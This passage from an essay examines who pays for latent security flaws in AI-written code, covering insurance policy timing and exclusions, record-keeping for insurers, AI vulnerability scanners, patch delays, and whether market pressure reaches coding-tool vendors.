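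Suppose 100 software firms each have a 1% chance of a $4 million breach next year. An insurer that covers all of them expects to pay for one breach, so it has to charge each firm about $40,000, plus its own expenses and profit. If a firm could halve its risk with better code review, and the insurer could verify this, the firm's premium would fall by about $20,000. The firm would get that saving at its next renewal, whether or not it would ever have had a breach.

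In practice, sellers still pay most of the premium for a late defect late, because policies usually last a year. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a Reed Smith lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, explains two ways to decide which year's policy applies. A claims-made policy covers claims brought against the company during the policy year. An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. Errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which cover errors in professional services, are typically claims-made.

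Suppose an AI agent writes code with a security hole for a software firm in January 2027. An attacker uses the hole in July 2029, but nobody notices until a customer sues the firm in March 2030. The firm buys a new insurance policy every January.

| Type of policy | Policy that would normally apply | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claims-made | 2030 | The policy must cover errors made as early as January 2027 |
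| Occurrence | 2029 | The breach, rather than the writing of the code, must count as the accident |

Neither type of policy makes the 2027 insurer pay for the hole, so that insurer has little reason to charge for it. If the firm shipped 100 such holes at the start of 2027 and claims over them arrived steadily for five years, a claims-made policy for 2027 would cover only the first 20. The rest would affect premiums from 2028 to 2031, if insurers found out about the risk at all. A firm that plans ahead would take those premiums into account, but a manager who needs to meet this year's budget might not.

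Claims-made policies can also leave late defects uninsured. Many have a retroactive date and don't cover errors made before it. Halbreich notes that insurers often choose the date the company first bought coverage from them, though they can often be persuaded to accept an earlier one. If the firm in the example had changed insurers in January 2029 and accepted that month as its retroactive date, the 2030 policy wouldn't cover a hole from 2027.

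Mergers create another gap in coverage. The acquired company usually buys "tail" coverage for its past conduct, and the buyer takes out a new policy for later conduct. Halbreich warns that a claim involving both periods can fall outside both policies. A coding tool that introduced the same kind of flaw before and after its vendor was acquired could easily produce such a claim.

Repeated flaws are a problem for vendors in particular, because insurance policies often treat related claims as a single claim. Halbreich discusses this for AI products whose output slowly gets worse, but the same rule could apply to a coding tool that gave hundreds of customers the same flaw. If lawsuits from the first customers used up the vendor's 2028 coverage, a related claim in 2030 could fall under that same exhausted policy. An older policy that still has money left may help the vendor, though, because it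 may predate the insurer's restrictions on AI.

### Why missing records make code hard to insure

Insurers can reward safe coding only if they can recognize it. In *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, Charpentier (2026) argues that their main difficulty is establishing who asked for the code, which tool wrote it, who reviewed it and who approved its release. In one of the article's examples, a coding assistant changes a login check, and months later a customer says that the change allowed an unauthorized transaction. If the company kept no records, its insurer has to judge what caused the loss and who is liable without reliable evidence.

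Charpentier argues that insurers need to know whether a company can reconstruct events after a loss, but doesn't claim that AI-written code is generally less secure than human code. The article therefore suggests that insurers ask not only whether an applicant uses AI but also, for example, whether agents are allowed to change payment or login code, whether the company keeps the prompts and the versions of its tools, and whether someone other than the person who prompted the tool reviews risky changes.

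Human approval may be a weak safeguard by itself. A junior employee may not understand the code, and a senior engineer may have too many changes to read. Charpentier borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. An insurer that gave a discount for every human signature would partly be rewarding approvals given without real review.

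Poor records also prevent insurers from learning which tools are safer. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, half of which use tool A and half tool B. In one year, tool A's code causes 50 breaches and tool B's causes 25. With complete records, the insurer could be fairly confident that A is riskier and charge its users more. If it could trace only a tenth of the breaches to a tool, it would see about five for A and two or three for B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the time it had collected enough cases, both vendors would probably have replaced their models.

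Insurers can get around part of this problem by examining the software instead of its history. An article from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that data on a company's vulnerabilities and resilience may become more important in pricing cyber risk. An insurer that scans a customer's systems and finds a vulnerability can raise the premium or demand a repair without knowing who wrote the code. The customer then has a good reason to fix it, but the toolmaker gets no feedback unless somebody also traces the code to its tool.

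Halbreich says that a risk manager often can't know what every product team is doing with AI, and that an insurer may treat a wrong answer on the application form as grounds to refuse a claim. A company that wrongly declares that people review all its AI-written code may pay premiums for years and still have to bear the loss. Halbreich advises policyholders to negotiate limits on these consequences. Such limits make sense for honest companies with messy records, but they also reduce the penalty for careless answers.

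### Are insurers excluding AI?

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses involving it even though their premiums don't account for that risk. Insurers call this "silent AI." Such a policy may cover a breach through a vulnerability in AI-written code like any other breach. The company is protected, but its premium doesn't depend on how it uses coding tools, so the policy gives it no reason to choose a safer tool.

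According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, insurers began adding AI exclusions and new wording to cyber and technology E&O policies ahead of the 2026 renewals. The law firm warns that insurers are narrowing different types of policy independently, so a company with several policies may find that none fully covers its loss. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) describes a similar concern about the gap between what insurers intend to cover and what their policies cover. Armilla AI, a partner in the underlying report, specializes in AI insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about such gaps.

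The change is far from complete. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) found in May that most cyber policies didn't yet contain express AI exclusions. The broadest exclusions have appeared in other kinds of insurance. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up one for certain management and professional liability policies, and it applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Verisk's exclusions matter less for leaked data, because general liability insurance mostly covers physical harm and already leaves out most digital losses.

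A blanket exclusion is a crude form of discipline. It leaves the deployer with the whole loss, which may lead a careful company to review its code more thoroughly, but it treats the best and worst coding tools alike. It may also be nearly impossible to apply when an AI wrote part of a program and nobody recorded which part.

Charpentier prefers requirements that depend on what the code does. An experimental program for internal use might need few controls, while code that handles logins or payments might need documented reviews, security scans and saved logs. Such terms would reward careful deployers and create records that insurers could later use to compare tools.

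### Would the premium reach the tool vendor?

An insurance premium paid by the deployer puts pressure on the tool vendor only if the deployer switches tools or credibly threatens to. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for a coding agent, and its insurer adds $40,000 to its premium because the agent often writes weak access checks. If an otherwise equal agent without this weakness costs $80,000, the firm saves $20,000 a year by switching. The first vendor then loses a customer years before anyone discovers the flaws in the code its agent wrote, as market discipline requires.

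But the insurer might also drop the surcharge if the firm paid $10,000 for a specialist to review every access check. The firm would then keep its agent, because the review is cheaper than switching. Society would get safer code, but the vendor would keep its $60,000 and learn nothing about the defects. This result seems more likely at first, because Charpentier's suggested questions are mostly about the deployer's controls and insurers lack the loss data they would need to set a surcharge for a particular tool.

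Insurers do have one strong reason to collect such data. If thousands of their customers use the same tool and it puts the same vulnerability in all their software, the claims could arrive together, as they did after CrowdStrike's update. An insurer can survive one $4 million breach a year much more easily than 500 in the same month. Even before it knows which tool is safest, it might therefore limit how many users of one tool it covers, or charge them more, which would penalize popular tools as well as unsafe ones.

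Insurers could penalize a vendor more directly through its own errors and omissions (E&O) premium, but vendors' contracts largely prevent this. If a vendor owes each customer at most a year's fees, its insurer risks little from those customers' claims and has little reason to charge more for insecure code. Claims from outsiders could be much larger, but they would raise the premium only if courts began to accept them or insurers expected courts to do so soon.

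An insurer that has paid for a customer's loss can also try to recover the money from whoever caused it, which is called subrogation. In the MOVEit litigation, one insurer is seeking reimbursement from Progress for what it spent on behalf of a policyholder. Insurers have lawyers, money and many similar claims, so they are better placed than a single small business to pursue a vendor. But an insurer generally gets only the rights its customer had, so the liability cap in a coding tool's contract would usually limit the insurer's claim too.

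## Does automated bug-finding shorten the delay enough to matter?

AI has also become very good at finding flaws in code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives results on CyberGym, an academic benchmark built from real vulnerabilities. Language models found under 20% of them at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If companies scanned all their code this way, they might find latent defects quickly.

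The optimistic argument goes roughly like this:

1. Searching code has become cheap, so a company can scan every change before release and rescan its old code regularly.
2. Defects therefore surface within days instead of years.
3. The logs still exist and the programmer remembers the change, so it is easier to trace the defect to a tool.
4. The company repairs the code before anyone exploits it, which costs far less than a breach.
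5. Customers learn how often each tool's code needs such repairs while they can still switch.

If an agent had written the Optus error in 2018 and a scanner had caught it that afternoon, the repair might have taken an hour, and Optus would have known which tool to blame. The evidence is strong that scanners can catch errors this early, weaker that quick repairs follow, and weakest that companies then learn which tool to blame.

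### More flaws found, at the same speed of repair

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, rated AI systems on a scale modeled on the levels of driving automation, where systems that leave less work to people rank higher. By October 2025, agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. The researchers then looked at whether AI had changed security in practice, using public records that included 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, the dates of fixes and the dates of known attacks.

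The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share with a high or critical severity score rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. In software where the bugs could be dated, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. People wrote those bugs long before AI coding tools existed, so the increase is in large part a clean-up of old code.

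AI probably caused a good part of the increase, but we can't tell how much from the records. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool. The figure for old bugs is also less reliable than it looks, because outside the Linux kernel the researchers could date only 2% to 3% of the records.

The records also don't show that defects in new code surface sooner. Finding a 15-year-old bug raises the average age of the bugs found that year, so the average could rise even if new bugs were surfacing faster. To find out, researchers would have to track defects from the year they were written, but for AI-written code, right-censoring is again a problem.

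Fixing a bug helps more when few others remain. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call this the question of whether bugs are sparse or dense. Removing one of six bugs makes a program noticeably safer, but removing one of 6,000 makes no real difference. The monthly count was still rising as of October 2026. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has checked the existing code, but coding tools keep adding new code to check.

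### Discovery, repair and installation

Feedback latency ends when someone who can act on a defect learns of it. But people remain exposed until someone fixes the code and everyone who runs it installs the fix, and neither step has clearly become faster.

Lbath and colleagues measured repair times in a sample of 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it was based on only 28 cases. None of the sampled notices credits an AI system, so they show the general pace of repair rather than how companies treat AI findings.

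In 2026, developers of Google's Chrome browser fixed bugs from outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, and in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI as the finder. The AI reports may have been handled faster because they came with better evidence or concerned more urgent flaws. Either way, a well-staffed team can evidently handle them quickly.

Maintainers who receive AI findings in bulk fix far fewer of them. The table gives some of the shares that Lbath and colleagues collected.

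| How the report reaches the maintainer | Program | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Through a service built into the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 71% |
| As one of a few selected reports | Google's Big Sleep | 94% |
| In bulk, after an outside firm's review | Anthropic | 25% |
| In bulk, sent directly | Anthropic | 5% |
| In bulk, from an older tool without a language model | syzbot, within 90 days | 26% |

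Across the bulk programs in the study, the share was 5% to 26%. How the reports were sent explains only part of the gap, because the programs covered different software and kinds of flaws, and maintainers have had less time to deal with the newest reports. The syzbot result suggests that the problem is older than AI. Volunteers have limited hours, and bulk reports add work they didn't ask for.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. In October it had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it lacked people to check them. Maintainers don't yet know about the rest, so feedback on those possible flaws is still delayed.

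The reports have improved. Daniel Stenberg, who closed curl's bug bounty because of poor AI-written reports, was describing a high volume of good ones by October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. This is better for security, but maintainers have to act on good reports, whereas they could reject the bad ones. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* argues that pressure from reports can also distort maintainers' work. It gives the example of the smart-card software OpenSC, whose developers proposed replacing a function partly because it kept attracting automated reports. SRLabs sells security audits by human experts, so it has an interest in this argument.

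AI can also help write the repairs, but this hasn't visibly sped up GitHub's review of security notices, which happens before its automatic alerts tell users to update. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 469 notices whose fixes showed signs of a coding agent. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review these and 19 days to review others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance.

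Organizations are also slow to install patches. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. They also cite a 2019 study in which some patches took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

Faster discovery would still help a great deal. Suppose a security hole used to take four years to find and three and a half months to fix, and users then took six months to install the fix.

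| Stage | Who controls it | Without early scanning | With early scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whoever scans the code | 48 months | 1 month |
| Repair | Whoever maintains the code | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Installation | Whoever runs the code | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | | 57.5 months | 10.5 months |

The total falls by more than 80% even though repair and installation take as long as before. But the risk per month of exposure changes over time. The last six months may carry more risk than the four years before them, because nobody exploits a vulnerability while it is unknown, and attackers can learn about it from the fix once that is public.

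Companies that write code for their own use can avoid most of this delay. If an agent writes a faulty access check for a phone company's own servers, the company can find the flaw, fix it and deploy the fix within a day. Even among companies that sell software, those that scan their own code seem to have gained the most so far. Lbath and colleagues report that Mozilla, Microsoft and the Chrome team shipped many times more fixes after doing so.

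### When an attacker finds the flaw first

A shorter feedback delay helps only if defenders find the vulnerability. An attacker who finds it also ends the delay, but by harming the victim, which is how Optus learned about the flaw in its subdomain.

So far, attacks don't seem to come any sooner. Lbath and colleagues used a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Among those listed within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and 24% to 30% were listed on or before the day of publication. They offer two explanations, but the records aren't enough to tell which is right. Defenders may have kept pace with a larger number of more serious flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale.

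The second explanation would be reassuring only briefly, because attackers can get similar tools. On twelve security benchmarks, models that anyone can download matched the scores of closed models about eight months later.

As more people search the same code, they are also more likely to find the same flaw. In an older estimate, the research organization RAND put the chance of someone else finding a secret vulnerability at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date.

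People who find a flaw usually give the maintainer 90 days before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the new limits start in 2027 and were set because of the greater risk that others will find the same flaws. Even Chrome's median fix time for outside reports was longer than 30 days. Unless maintainers speed up or get extensions, many flaws could become public before there is a fix. The shorter deadline puts pressure on whoever maintains the code, who may be a volunteer, but not on the company whose tool wrote it.

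### Does the market reward security, or does the buyer pay twice?

The companies that sell coding agents now also sell products that check code for security holes. Anthropic opened one, Claude Security, to its large business customers in April (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). Axios described OpenAI's product, Codex Security, as an entry into a growing market where AI companies compete with established security firms (*OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews*, 2026).

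Both products read a customer's code and write a threat model, which describes how attackers could reach the program and what data needs protection. They then look for security holes and propose repairs for a person to approve. Codex Security also tries to reproduce each hole in an isolated copy of the program before reporting it, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, its product keeps scanning as the code changes and reconsiders a repair whenever the relevant code changes. Both companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes.

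An optimist can point to these products as market discipline at work, since customers pay for secure code and vendors therefore spend money on finding vulnerabilities. Demand is considerable. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that thousands of organizations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with Claude Security since April.

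A less flattering interpretation is that customers pay once for an agent that introduces security flaws and again for a scanner that finds them. OpenAI says something close to this in *Codex Security now in research preview*, where it writes that agents speed up development and so make security review "an increasingly critical bottleneck." It also recommends running another product, Codex Code Review, on the fixes Codex Security proposes. A customer could therefore pay OpenAI to write the code, find the flaw, fix it and check the fix.

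Charging separately for checks can be fair. A thorough search uses a lot of computing power, and someone building a weekend game may not want to pay for it. Companies were already paying for human security reviews before AI wrote any code.

Prevention depends on whether a vendor earns more by writing safer code. A scan costs about the same whether the code has two security holes or twenty, because the model has to read all of it, so a vendor that improved its agent would lose little scanning revenue, though it would lose some repair revenue. A bigger problem is that the vendor doesn't have to pay for what its scanner misses. Anthropic's *Claude Security* tells customers that Claude can make mistakes and that they should review every proposed patch. The usual disclaimers presumably cover holes the scanner misses, as they do holes the agent writes.

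Scanners might still discipline vendors by giving buyers information. Suppose a firm uses two coding agents, and an independent scanner finds 40 serious holes a month in one agent's code and 10 in the other's for the same amount of work. The firm can switch to the safer agent within weeks. Without a scanner, buyers can't judge security even after using the code. With one, they can, at least for the kinds of holes that scanners detect.

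Other buyers wouldn't benefit from this unless the firm published its results. When a company fixes a vulnerability before release, there is usually no CVE record, breach or news coverage, so early discovery leaves less public evidence of which tools write bad code. Outsiders can't easily collect that evidence. Anthropic's terms let customers scan only code that they own and have the right to scan, so a hospital couldn't use Claude Security to inspect a supplier's program before buying it.

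A vendor that sells both an agent and a scanner is in a better position to learn. If its customer agreements let it study the scanner's findings, it could see which mistakes the agent keeps making and train the next model to avoid them.

Vendors also pay for some checking. Anthropic offers free scans with its strongest models to open-source projects that opt in, although it doesn't owe those projects anything. Maintainers who asked for scans may act on more of the results than those who got unrequested reports. Anthropic (2026) admitted when announcing the program that its earlier work with partners had found many vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reduced risk enough.

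### Does the checker miss what the writer missed?

OpenAI advertises in *Codex now generally available* that Codex reviews "both human-written code and its own output." A model that checks its own code may miss the mistakes it typically makes. SRLabs calls this arrangement self-referential when a team treats the AI's findings as decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent writes code with 100 holes and a checker catches 80% of ordinary holes. If all 100 are ordinary, 20 remain. If half come from a blind spot that the checker shares, it misses those 50 and 10 of the others, so 60 remain, even though the review would look just as clean.

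Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and use the majority answer, which works well if the versions fail on different inputs. On a benchmark, three versions written by language models achieved only 43% of the gain expected from independent ones, according to Lbath and colleagues. If each version were wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time with independent errors, and 6.9% of the time with only 43% of that gain.

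This is decent evidence that AI-written programs share errors, but it doesn't test whether a model checking code would miss the same errors as a model writing it. A model told to look for security holes may notice one that it overlooked while trying to make a program work. The experiments by Wu and colleagues also suggest this, because most of the models they retested did better when given a single sentence asking for secure code. A scanner from another company might help further, although in those experiments models from different companies often left out the same unstated rules.

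Those rules are the hardest case, because the checker may lack the same information the agent lacked when it wrote the code. Suppose nobody told the agent that only doctors may open a patient's record, so it let every employee open it. Claude Security writes its threat model from the code, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can therefore miss facts about how a company uses the program. A threat model based on this code might well treat access by every employee as intended. Customers can correct the threat model, but only if they know the rule matters, in which case they could have told the agent from the start.

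Outside firms assessed 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong security skills, and confirmed 90.6% of them. Few of those findings were false alarms, but this doesn't settle whether automated bug-finding shortens the delay enough to matter, because nobody knows how many security holes the model misses in real software.

The evidence on repairs has a similar gap. OpenAI reports that customers' teams rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a system for finding and repairing flaws. But a low rollback rate doesn't show that the fixes removed the vulnerabilities completely. Human fixes can be incomplete too. In a 2017 study of 4,080 of them, about 7% left part of the vulnerability in place.

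### Software written and repaired on demand

In the most hopeful version of the argument, there is no old code. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines that people will ask an AI for a program when they need it and delete it afterwards. A security flaw in such a program has little time to surface. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study, and the same flaw may not exist in anyone else's program.

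For software that people keep, Schneier imagines a "self-healing network" in which agents constantly scan programs and repair them automatically. This would shorten all three stages. It would also require new license agreements, because software makers currently decide when to issue repairs. If a hospital's agent patched a supplier's program and broke it, somebody would have to decide who was liable. Schneier leaves that question to policymakers.

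The essay is deliberately optimistic, but Schneier lists several things that could go wrong. AI may be worse at repairing code than at finding flaws, because repair requires a broader understanding of the program. Many connected devices have no security team or can't accept updates. Plenty of "instant" programs will stay in use for years. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that this kind of AI-written software was generally full of vulnerabilities, though coding tools have improved since then.

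Variety may help less than Schneier hopes, since the voting experiment suggests that programs written by language models often fail in the same places. Deleting software can also make the harm it causes harder to trace. Suppose a landlord asks an AI for a program to sort rental applications, uses it for one afternoon and deletes it. If the program left the applicants' passport scans open to the internet, they may circulate for years. By the time an applicant discovers the leak, there may be no code to examine.

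### An earlier bill, sometimes for someone else

Suppose a coding tool writes the same security flaw into 1,000 companies' programs. Without early scanning, attackers exploit it at 20 of the companies after four years. Each breach costs $4 million, split equally between the company and the people whose data leaked. With early scanning, each company finds and repairs the flaw in the first month for $2,000.

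| Who pays | Breaches after four years | Repairs in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 companies | $40 million | $2 million |
| People whose data leaked | $40 million | Nothing |
| Tool vendor, under a typical contract | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Total | About $80 million | $2 million |

Here early discovery prevents nearly all the harm and spares people who never chose the tool. The remaining cost falls on the companies that did choose it, soon enough for them to complain or switch. But the much smaller harm also lowers the vendor's expected penalty under the earlier formula, so the vendor has less reason to prevent the hole unless customers do switch. It might leave its customers to spend $2 million on repairs rather than spend $1.5 million on prevention itself.

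Even when a flaw is found early, the cost can fall on someone other than the company. If the flaw is in a free software package, a volunteer may fix it, and every company that uses the package has to install the fix. If an attacker is the one who finds it early, the people whose data is in the database are still harmed, only sooner. And if a scanner finds the flaw but nobody fixes it, the loss may still come after four years, though the company can no longer say it didn't know.
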